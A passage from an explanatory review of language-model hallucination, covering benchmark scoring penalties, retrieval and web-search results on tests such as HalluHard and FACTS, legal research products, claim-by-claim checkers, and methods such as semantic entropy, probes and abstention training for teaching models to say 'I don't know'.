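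However, the formula can penalise a model for answering one more question correctly, because the hallucination rate can rise. Consider a model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong and 10 declined, which is close to Claude Fable 5.1's result. If it answered one of the declined questions correctly, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose 0.11 because its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%. The loss is negligible in practice, but a scoring rule should not penalise a correct answer, and the net score does not.

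The other 85% of the index mostly measures whether a model completes a task or gets an answer right. It includes a set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond, which counts for 10% and awards credit only for a correct answer. So the index gives twice as much weight to this one accuracy test as to a low hallucination rate.

Among developers, Anthropic has gone furthest in its published results, reporting a net score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues regard this as better than accuracy, though a 50% confidence threshold is too low for many uses, and they suggest stating the threshold in the prompt. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it published abstentions and errors separately for SimpleQA, so readers could at least apply their own penalty.

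Smaller benchmarks have also adopted penalties. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, deducts points for specified errors and allows a negative score on a question, on the grounds that misleading the user with fabricated details is worse than failing to help. Like most of the examples above, it uses a penalty but not an open rubric. As of November 2026, no major leaderboard seems to state numerical penalties in its questions.

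It is harder to tell whether penalties have changed how models behave. Google sharply cut Gemini's wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, as one would expect if developers respond to scoring. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released seven months after its own researchers published their proposal, rarely declined a question on the same test. Both companies changed many other things between versions, so neither case isolates the effect of scoring.

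A developer could test this by training two copies of a model in the same way, but selecting versions of one by accuracy and versions of the other by a score that penalises wrong answers. If the second copy gave fewer false answers in ordinary conversations, where nobody mentions a penalty, that would be good evidence for the incentive argument. No developer appears to have published such a comparison for a leading model.

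## Do web search and supplied documents solve the problem?

A model that lacks a fact can look it up instead of guessing or abstaining. This works very well for short questions with answers that are easy to find. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which GPT-5-thinking, with web search, answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the test's questions are probably faulty. In the four-model experiment on error penalties, GPT-5 got 49% right from memory. Search helps much less with long answers. On *HalluHard*'s own test, the best model hallucinated in 30.2% of cases even with web search, mostly by making claims that the cited source did not support.

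### From a question to a cited answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program turns the question into a search query, fetches passages that look relevant, and places them in the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer and cites the passages. The passages can come from the web, a company's files or a document that the user uploads. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an open-book exam, since the model can read the relevant text instead of relying on an imprecise record of its training data.

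Errors can arise at every step. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI, a legal research product that uses retrieval, gave the "undue burden" test as current law for deciding whether an abortion restriction is constitutional. The US Supreme Court established that test in Planned Parenthood v. Casey in 1992 but overruled Casey in 2022, in Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization. Federal courts now use rational basis review, which a law passes far more easily.

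A search could cause this error by missing the right document. Most retrieval systems rank documents by how closely their text resembles the query, and thirty years of judgments discuss abortion and undue burdens. The system might fetch five of those judgments and leave out Dobbs.

A retrieval system might also fetch an outdated page, such as a 2019 study guide, and even an accurate summary of that guide would give the wrong legal test. Law is especially prone to this because an overruled judgment stays in the database with its wording unchanged. The wording also doesn't show whether a rule from one state applies in another. The system therefore needs information about dates and jurisdictions as well as similar text.

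Even with Dobbs in the prompt, the model might answer from what it learned in training. Magesh and colleagues warn that this can happen when the training data contain far more text about one rule than about a competing one. They suggest this as a likely cause of errors and don't measure how often it happens, but lawyers had written about the undue burden test for decades before Dobbs rejected it.

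The model can also combine two sources into a claim that neither supports. One passage might explain that Dobbs returned decisions about abortion to elected legislatures, and another might explain that a state's supreme court applies a strict test under the state's own constitution. If the model writes that Dobbs requires state courts to apply a strict test, each part of the sentence comes from a source, but neither source shows that Dobbs requires the test.

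Finally, the model might cite Dobbs for the claim that courts apply the undue burden test. A reader who checks only that the case exists will find a real Supreme Court decision, but would have to read it to learn that it abolished the test.

### What the 30.2% counts

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and computer code. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The model being tested is told to cite sources for factual claims.

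To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of law, research and medicine. They took up to five claims at random from each answer, or at most 1,500 per field. They counted a claim as hallucinated if its reference was wrong or if the source did not support it. For code, they judged 600 whole answers and failed any that used a non-existent package, function or argument.

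The table gives the percentage hallucinated for the two models that they tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

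The headline figure is the unweighted average of the rates for four fields, three measured as a share of claims and one as a share of answers. It therefore gives neither the chance that a given sentence is false nor the chance that a given answer contains an error. A true claim also counts as hallucinated if the cited source does not support it. The questions are deliberately hard. For example, half of the research questions concern papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Newer models have since replaced both models in the table, so the rates describe early 2026 rather than the present.

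Search helped most in research and medicine, where it cut Claude's hallucination rate by about two-thirds. In law, it helped Claude somewhat but did not help GPT-5.2. Many of the legal questions resemble exam problems, such as whether a witness may repeat what the defendant told him the night before an alleged crime. A search can find the rule on hearsay, but the model still has to apply it, which may be why search helped less there. In code, Claude's rate rose by three percentage points with search, while GPT-5.2's halved.

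### Real sources, unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted wrong references separately from claims that the cited source did not support. With search, the share of Claude's claims with a wrong reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share that the cited source did not support fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Combined with the overall rates in the table, these figures imply that, with search, about 23% of Claude's claims and 46% of GPT-5.2's cited a real source that did not support them.

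In one such case, a model cited the SimpleQA paper with all the citation details correct, but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA actually requires answers that do not change over time. Looking up the paper's title would not reveal this error.

Part of the cause is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links in their search results. A model might see only a paper's title and a few lines of summary, then have to write about its methods. This should be easier to fix than a gap in the model's knowledge, since a better tool could fetch the missing text.

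Fan and colleagues think the models' choice of sources probably explains the difference in unsupported claims. Claude cited encyclopaedias much more often than GPT-5.2, which more often retrieved research papers. If this explanation is right, some of Claude's advantage came from citing sources that are easier to read, and a scientist who needs the original paper would see a smaller advantage than the one in the table.

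Errors also carry over from one answer to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answers reappeared later in the conversation, and hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the three fields that required citations. The model's earlier answers are part of its prompt, so when the model writes its third answer, the prompt contains any details it invented in the first as well as the retrieved documents. In code, however, the rate tended to fall, probably because follow-up requests were narrower, such as fixing a single function.

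### Short questions that need several searches

Google's FACTS Search benchmark falls between SimpleQA and HalluHard. Its 1,884 questions have short answers that usually take more than one search to find. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of naming the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. A model has to identify the creator, find a list of his films and compare their dates. All the models use the same search engine, so differences in their scores reflect how well they search and read.

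Of every 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 84 correctly and 12 incorrectly, and declined 4. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 73 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declined 17. By March 2026 the top score had risen only slightly, to 85.56% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko.

These results are much better than those in HalluHard, but about one in eight of Gemini 3 Pro's attempted answers was still wrong. The test is harder than ordinary use because Google removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and some that a Gemini model could answer with an ordinary search. A mistake early in the chain also makes the later steps wrong. If a model is right 95% of the time at each of three steps, it will get all three right only about 86% of the time.

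### Answering from a supplied document

When a user uploads a document, the model doesn't have to search for one, so any remaining errors come from how it reads the document or writes the answer. The FACTS Grounding benchmark tests this with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, from fields such as finance, medicine and law. People wrote the requests, and the model must give long answers using only the document. Google designed the benchmark, and its data-science platform, Kaggle, runs it.

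In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 at about 70% each. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, five points below its predecessor, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5. In March 2026, Doroshenko listed GPT-5.2 first, at 76.17%.

An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim or is too vague to address the request, so a score of 74% does not mean that 26% of the sentences were unsupported. As with OpenAI's figures for whole responses, the rate per claim could be far lower, at about 1.5% if each answer makes 20 independent claims.

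The scores also depend on two language models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers. Their published rates imply that people accepted 252 answers and rejected 68. Gemini caught 33 of the 68 bad answers but rejected 42 good ones. GPT-5 caught 46 but rejected 69 good ones. A judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with the human raters more often than either model did, but it would have caught none of the bad answers.

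On that sample, the two judges' scores would have averaged about 70%, compared with 79% from people. The leaderboard may therefore make models look less faithful than they are, and gaps of a few points between models are weak evidence of a real difference, particularly as both judges come from companies whose models compete on the test.

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a separate leaderboard for which each model summarises a set of articles. Vectara's own detection model gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The articles are private, so outsiders cannot check the scores, and Vectara has a commercial interest in the detector.

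*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper on Vectara's work, reports that models add unsupported information or contradict the text even when they have the relevant passage. Because existing detectors had limitations, the company's researchers built FaithJudge. It gives a language model examples of hallucinations that people have marked, then asks it to judge a new answer. The researchers use it to evaluate summaries, answers to questions and text generated from data. A model's hallucination rate on either Vectara leaderboard can't be compared with its FACTS score, because the documents, requests and judges all differ.

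### Legal research products in 2024

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy retrieval products marketed as avoiding hallucinations. In February 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Magesh and colleagues tested that product, along with Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI and LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI. They registered their plan in advance, wrote more than 200 questions, and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

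The products hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports rates of 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw and 43% for GPT-4, which answered without a legal database. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary of the earlier preprint, reports rates of more than 34% for Westlaw and more than 17% for the other two products.

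Lexis+ AI was the best of the three, with 65% of its answers accurate, compared with 42% for Westlaw. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but was much less useful, because more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. Fewer than 40 of every 100 were complete, and at least 17 of those were hallucinated, so its error rate among complete answers was above 40%, about twice that of Lexis+ AI.

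Retrieval ought to have prevented some of the errors. Westlaw's product invented a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, a text that anyone can look up. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's mistaken premise that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage, then added more false information about the case. Magesh and colleagues chose questions to expose weaknesses, so a lawyer's routine questions might produce fewer errors.

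The study is now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advised caution because the study appears to cover older versions of the products. HalluHard offers a rough, more recent comparison, since it takes most of its legal questions from the same study. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, with ordinary web search, hallucinated in about a third of the claims checked. These figures don't show whether legal products have improved, because they come from general models and measure the share of claims, not answers. They do suggest that a stronger model with a search engine can't replace a well-designed legal database.

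### Checking an answer one claim at a time

A separate program can check the finished answer against its sources. It splits the answer into single claims, looks for evidence on each, and marks each one as supported or not. "Dobbs, decided in 2022, replaced the undue burden test with rational basis review" makes at least three claims, which are that Dobbs was decided in 2022, that it ended the undue burden test, and that it adopted rational basis review. Checking them separately shows which part is wrong.

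In Fan and colleagues' checker, a language model writes a search query for each claim and receives five possible sources. It decides whether they are enough and can search up to four more times. The program then downloads the full web pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. Another step compares the claim with these passages and gives separate verdicts on whether the reference is right and whether the source supports the claim. If the evidence is insufficient, a model with its own web search takes over.

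Fan and colleagues' checker has an advantage over SAFE, an older and widely used checker, because it reads full documents. SAFE uses only the short extracts on a search results page, so it can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. In a comparison on more than 120 claims, SAFE agreed with human verdicts on the content 81.8% of the time, and the newer checker agreed 87.9% of the time. Two postgraduate students who independently judged the same claims agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so some of the newer checker's disagreements with the human verdicts probably concern claims that are hard for anyone to judge.

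The checker's error rate of near 12% is still large compared with the rate of unsupported claims it has to measure, which is about 30%. If it misjudged 12% of supported claims and 12% of unsupported ones, a model with a true rate of 24% would appear to have a rate of 30%. The real errors may not be split so evenly, and the comparison covered only ten answers, all to research questions. But small differences between models on HalluHard could easily come from the checker's errors.

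Splitting an answer can cause mistakes, because a claim may depend on the text around it. In code, for example, a model may define a function in one part of its answer and use it in another. A checker given only the second part will search the web for the function, find nothing and mark it as invented. Fan and colleagues ran into this problem, so they judged coding answers as a whole. Their checker also takes only claims that come with a reference, so the rate leaves out false statements without a citation.

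A source can also support a claim that is false. If an answer gives the undue burden test as current law and cites Casey, a checker that reads Casey will find the test there and approve the claim. To catch the error, the checker would have to search for later decisions that overruled Casey too.

### Time and money

Models on FACTS Search averaged three to five searches per question. Each search may depend on the results of the one before, so the delays add up, and the model also has to process all the retrieved text. Searching more did not always improve accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches and had the highest accuracy, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.7 and scored 16 points lower.

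Checking can take far more work than answering. Answers in Fan and colleagues' sample had about 12 claims each. At the maximum of five searches and 1,500 words of evidence per claim, the checker would make 60 searches and read 18,000 words to verify one answer. In practice it needed fewer searches, and those for ten answers cost about $0.11. The language model that judged the claims cost extra, but the whole process still cost about a third as much as using an OpenAI model with web search.

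This cost is trivial for one legal memo, but search fees alone would be about $11,000 a day for a chatbot that handles a million questions a day, if every answer resembled these. The two students took around ten hours to judge their ten answers, so human checking at that scale is not feasible. A developer could save money by checking only answers where an error would be serious, but would then need a way to identify those answers.

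### Questions that no source can answer

Retrieval cannot supply a fact that nobody has recorded, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday or who will win next year's election. Magesh and colleagues point out that some legal questions have no definite answer in any document because no court has decided them. Search also cannot show whether the woman asking about a drug is pregnant, or whether an agent ran the test it reported running, although the agent's log might show whether the test ran.

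In these cases the model should abstain, but related documents can lead it to answer instead. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tests this by asking for a figure that the supplied document does not contain. It has 204 questions and places the document among a large amount of other text. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 avoided inventing a figure 98.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, though it ran as an agent, which may have given it an advantage.

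GPT-5.5's result contrasts with its frequent guessing on AA-Omniscience. The model seems much better at recognising that a document lacks a fact than at recognising that its own memory does. A document has definite limits, and a model can read all of it. The result comes from one industry analyst's test of a narrow kind of question, so it cannot show how models behave when given a vague request and 20 loosely related web pages.

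### Which tasks benefit most

Retrieval removes most errors when a short, current passage states the answer. For example, supplying both scientists' profiles removed nearly all the errors in Hu and colleagues' two-choice questions. Retrieval is well suited to questions about names, dates, prices and the contents of a known document. A company that answers customers' questions from a manual can also keep the manual up to date, which nobody can do for the web.

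Web search removes fewer errors from a literature review, a legal argument or a medical report with dozens of citations, because the model has to find several sources, notice which ones are outdated, and describe each one accurately. A reader who opened every citation would find most of the errors on Fan and colleagues' research questions, where the usual error was a claim that the source did not support. The reader could still miss an error if the model correctly summarized an outdated source, such as the 2019 study guide.

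## Can a model tell when it does not know?

A language model can tell to some extent, because it carries information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers can use this information by comparing repeated answers, reading the model's internal state or training the model to abstain. In small open models, the best training methods have removed more than half of the wrong answers, but the share of right answers lost with them varies widely. The information also often becomes less reliable on new subjects, and it can look the same for a well-known fact and for an error that the model makes every time.

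### Asking the same question ten times

When a model is guessing, its answer tends to change if someone repeats the question. Semantic entropy, a method Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, measures how much the answers differ in meaning.

Suppose a user wants to know when a little-known painter was born. A program sends the question to the model ten times, at a setting that lets its answers vary. Eight answers give 1871, some as a bare number and some in a full sentence, and two give 1874. A second model groups two answers together if each implies the other. Without this step, "1871" and "She was born in 1871" would count as different answers.

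*HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula, in which each p is the share of answers in one group:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

For the 8–2 split, the entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or about 0.50. If the model had given ten different years, each group would have a share of 0.1 and the entropy would be about 2.30, the highest possible with ten answers. Ten identical answers would give zero. A program with a cutoff of 1 would release 1871 for the 8–2 split and abstain if all ten years were different.

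The method fails if the model repeats its error, a case the CEDAR team left unsolved. If a mistake in an old catalogue spread across the web and the model gives 1874 all ten times, the entropy is zero. Entropy can also be high when the answers are correct. If a user asks for any one paper by a prolific chemist, a model could name ten different real papers, and its entropy would be as high as if it had invented them.

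Generating ten answers also costs about ten times as much as generating one, and the second model may have to make up to 90 comparisons (45 pairs, each in both directions). The answer-twice remedy in the four-model experiment on error penalties is a similar, cheaper method. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) lowers the cost with a Bayesian estimate of the entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids generating repeated answers by predicting the entropy from the model's internal state, but this does not help detect an error that all the answers would share.

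### Reading the model's internal state

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the hidden states of answers already marked right or wrong. The probe in *Grounding Probes* (2026) averages the hidden states over the tokens of a response, multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight and adds up the results. It leaves out the question and the source document because faithful and unfaithful responses to the same document share those tokens. Once the model has processed the text, the probe takes less than half a millisecond.

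In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested a simple probe on three models of about 7 billion parameters. They report a score of 95.2% on the scale that Hu and colleagues used for detectors, where guessing scores 50%. The probe did at least as well as twelve more elaborate designs. They also found that the average hidden state for hallucinated examples differs from the average for the others mainly in one direction, and that detection fell to chance when they removed that direction.

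They used paired examples in a controlled setting, where the signal is easier to study and probably easier to find than in everyday use. Methods that read the model's internal state did much worse on Hu and colleagues' questions, as did methods that compare repeated answers.

A probe can also score well by picking up on how the test was built. If researchers take the true answers from an encyclopaedia and have a model write the false ones, the probe may learn to tell the two styles apart. *PARALLAX* (2026) tries to separate this effect from real detection in twelve model architectures. Its researchers chose which layers to read before they saw any results, so they could not pick the ones that happened to work best.

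### Do probes work on new subjects and models?

Earlier research found that the activity of fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers, a main component of a transformer, could predict its errors on trivia questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, examined whether this carries over to other subjects. They gave five open models 1,000 questions in each of six fields: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. For each field they trained a classifier on the neurons' activity, then tested it on all six.

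The classifiers averaged 78.3% in their own field and 56.3% in the others. The code classifier averaged only 58.5% even in its own field. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in a model's neurons and that developers must calibrate such detectors separately for each field.

However, their tasks differ in more than subject. The finance task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence, and the code task is to spot security flaws. Many people would not call a mistake in either a hallucination, and a classifier could fail to carry over because the task had changed. Each classifier's neurons were also selected from more than 300,000 using at most 1,000 examples. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons used by either version were used by both. A less selective probe might therefore carry over better.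 Still, a hospital would have little reason to trust a detector tuned on trivia before testing it on medical questions.

Outsiders cannot read the hidden states of most commercial models. *Grounding Probes* instead gives the finished response to an open model, the observer, and probes the observer's hidden states, so the same probe can check text from any model. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) also studies hallucination detection using another model's hidden states, but it marks individual tokens instead of whole answers.

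Its test data show why one cutoff may not suit every model. Hallucinated passages make up 59% of the tokens from TinyLlama, a very small model, but only 6% of those from Mistral 7B, which answered from documents. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinated tokens and 10% of the others. About 92% of its flags on TinyLlama's text would be correct, but only about 32% of those on Mistral's.

If an observer can find the errors, it is also less clear what a probe measures. The probe could be detecting something in the text, such as an unusual combination of names, rather than the writing model's own uncertainty. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to catch errors, but it does matter for whether a model can tell that it doesn't know.

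### Why a familiar name can lead to invention

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, decline to answer. They built a simplified copy of the model out of features, components that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a place or a type of request. They traced how the features influence one another, then checked their conclusions by strengthening or weakening the same features in the real model.

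When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. These features seem to be active by default whenever the model is acting as a chatbot, and unfamiliar names activate them more strongly. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features linked to him activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When they artificially activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

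The default seems to come from post-training. When the researchers used the model as a plain text predictor and prompted it with "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball".

The mechanism goes wrong with names that the model has learned only a little about. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined to answer when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors. For Karpathy, several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, even though the model lacked the fact. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about him too. This effect of familiar names may help explain why invented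 references tend to credit people who are already heavily cited.

A model's familiarity with an entity is therefore poor evidence that it knows a particular fact about it. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes an extreme case in which the small model Gemma 2 2B, working in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Changing the strength of the model's "known entity" features still had an effect, even though what it had learned was wrong.

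Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is incomplete. They had to change the features by much more than the features vary naturally, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examines the choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models from five families. When the researchers raised the strength of an intervention from 1 to 3, a measure that presumably counts false commitments to an answer fell in all ten models. It fell from 38% to 15% in one Qwen model but only from 43% to 41% in a Gemma model. At a strength of 1,000, most of the models were back near their starting rates. The effect therefore appears in models from more than one company, but a developer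 could not use the same adjustment for every model.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

A developer can also change the model itself through supervised abstention training, which involves finding questions the model cannot answer and training it to respond to them with "I don't know". Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, R-Tuning, in *TruthRL*. They collected 256 answers to each training question, and if none was right, they replaced the reference answer with "I don't know".

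R-Tuning worked poorly on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. On CRAG, the question set from Meta's 2024 competition, the model's wrong answers from memory fell from 44.5% to 39.5% of all questions, but its right answers fell from 40.1% to 25.8%, so it lost nearly three right answers for every wrong one it avoided. The training also taught the model to decline problems it could solve. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in the training, it abstained on 91.3% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%.

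TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, scoring a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. It samples several responses from the model to each question, compares each response's score with the group's average, and makes the above-average responses more likely.

If a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is −0.5, so the abstention is above average. If it contains two right answers, one abstention and one wrong answer, the average is 0.25, so the abstention is below average. The model therefore learns to abstain more on questions it usually gets wrong and less on those it usually gets right. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the model almost stopped abstaining when the reward scored abstentions and wrong answers equally.

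With retrieved documents, Llama's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Answering from memory is a better test of whether a model can tell when it does not know. Averaged over four question sets, Llama's wrong answers from memory fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its accuracy fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, lost more accuracy, dropping from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

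### The right answers that training takes away

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of training with different data and found a larger drawback. Its own method adjusts the reward for abstaining on each question. If at least one response in the group is right, the program treats the question as within the model's knowledge and scores an abstention −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, an abstention earns +1. In a first stage of training, only right answers are rewarded on half of the questions, so that the model explores what it can answer before it learns to decline.

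The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The right, abstained and wrong columns are percentages of all questions, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right, as % of attempts | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 41 | −17 | −127 |
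| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 | 57 | 6 | −30 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 56 | 13 | −75 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 75 | 23 | 0 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 72 | 26 | −7 |

KARL raised accuracy by four points over the untrained model and cut wrong answers by 39 points. But the third row shows that the same model could learn to answer 56% of the questions correctly. Compared with that result, KARL led to about 14 fewer right answers and 27 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, while training with TruthRL's reward led to 21 fewer right answers and 32 fewer wrong ones. Some of the lost right answers would have been lucky guesses, so the loss of real knowledge is smaller.

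KARL's rule leads the model to answer more often, so KARL scores higher than TruthRL's reward when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, but lower when it is 3. If a model gets a question right once in eight tries, the rule punishes it for abstaining, even though its answer will usually be wrong.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the model. With TruthRL's reward, Gao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 83% of the same questions, and its accuracy fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. They call the extreme case the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so nearly every update favours abstaining. In one run with small batches of questions, Llama reached 100% abstention. Every response then earned the same score, so the model could learn nothing more.

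A small change in the reward for abstaining can greatly change a model's answers. When Wei and colleagues raised this reward from 0 to 0.5, wrong answers fell by another 3.6 points, but right answers fell by about 6. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 2-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice medical questions almost never abstained when the reward was −0.5 and always abstained when it was 0.3. On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone didn't reduce hallucination, because the starting model so rarely said "I don't know" that there was little to reward.

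### A separate judge of the model's answers

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train a second component to decide which of its answers to release. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. The selector is a modified copy of the model, trained on 8,000 of the original's answers to 2,000 trivia questions, with each answer marked right or wrong. It takes only the question and the proposed answer as input, and estimates the chance that the answer is right.

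The selector was compared with a simpler filter, like Moon's, that relies on the original model's calibrated judgement of its own answer. On new trivia questions, averaged over confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%, the filter released answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those were wrong. The selector released answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. Per 1,000 questions, the filter gave about 155 right answers and 46 wrong ones, while the selector gave about 264 right and 45 wrong. Training therefore recovered a lot of information about which answers were right that the model's own judgement had missed.

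Terven and colleagues tried four versions of reinforcement learning and found no consistent improvement. This is weak evidence against the method in general, because they trained each version on only 504 questions with a single machine, while Gao and colleagues used 19,200 examples.

The selector, calibrated only on trivia, also did badly on new material. On NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, it beat the filter but scored worse than a program that always abstains. Automatic grading may have made the results look slightly worse than they were, because it accepts only answers that match a listed wording. However, a partial human check supported the result on trivia.

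### How much do models know about their own ignorance?

These results count against the structural objection that a language model has no basis for deciding when to abstain. They are stronger evidence than the SimpleQA figures because they compare the same model before and after training. In TruthRL's average results for Llama answering from memory, wrong answers fell by about 61% and right answers by 3%, whereas random abstention would have cut both by the same proportion. On the hardest CRAG questions, where hardly any method found a right answer even with documents, the trained model abstained 84.5% of the time.

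The evidence is mixed on whether these methods work on new subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers did little better than chance outside the field they were trained on, and Terven and colleagues' selector did no better than always abstaining on a second set of factual questions. But KARL, trained on general questions, still cut Llama's wrong answers on biomedical ones from 43.9% to 9.5%, with slightly higher accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is that a probe or selector uses a fixed cutoff, which can be too strict or too lax for a new subject. However, the studies used different models and tests, so their results are only loosely comparable.

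Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most of it from short questions. Whether larger models have a better signal mostly has to be inferred from their behaviour, such as Gemini's large fall in wrong answers on AA-Omniscience. Their developers could run the same probes but have published little about it.

### Long answers and agents

Abstention is a crude way to handle doubt in a long answer. If one of a biography's 12 claims is doubtful, a model that declines to write the biography also withholds the 11 sound ones. Gao and colleagues concede that a reward with three grades suits such answers poorly.

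Researchers have therefore tried to judge claims separately. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests semantic entropy on single claims by using 25 fresh responses to the same prompt and checking whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. It then calculates the entropy over those three groups. Testing 12 claims this way takes 300 checks. The method can also miss errors in a new way, because an invented detail would have zero entropy if none of the 25 responses mentioned it or if all 25 contradicted it.

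*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training models either to decline to answer or to mark the uncertain claims within an answer, depending on how much risk the user accepts. On SimpleQA, the resulting small model was about as well calibrated as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it got fewer questions right. SimpleQA asks for single facts, so the result doesn't show how well marking uncertain claims works in a long report.

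*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards agents that search the web for declining to answer. The size of the reward depends on how capable the agent seems to be on each question. It falls if the agent starts declining too often and rises if the agent declines too rarely. The method addresses cases where an agent has searched and still lacks the answer.

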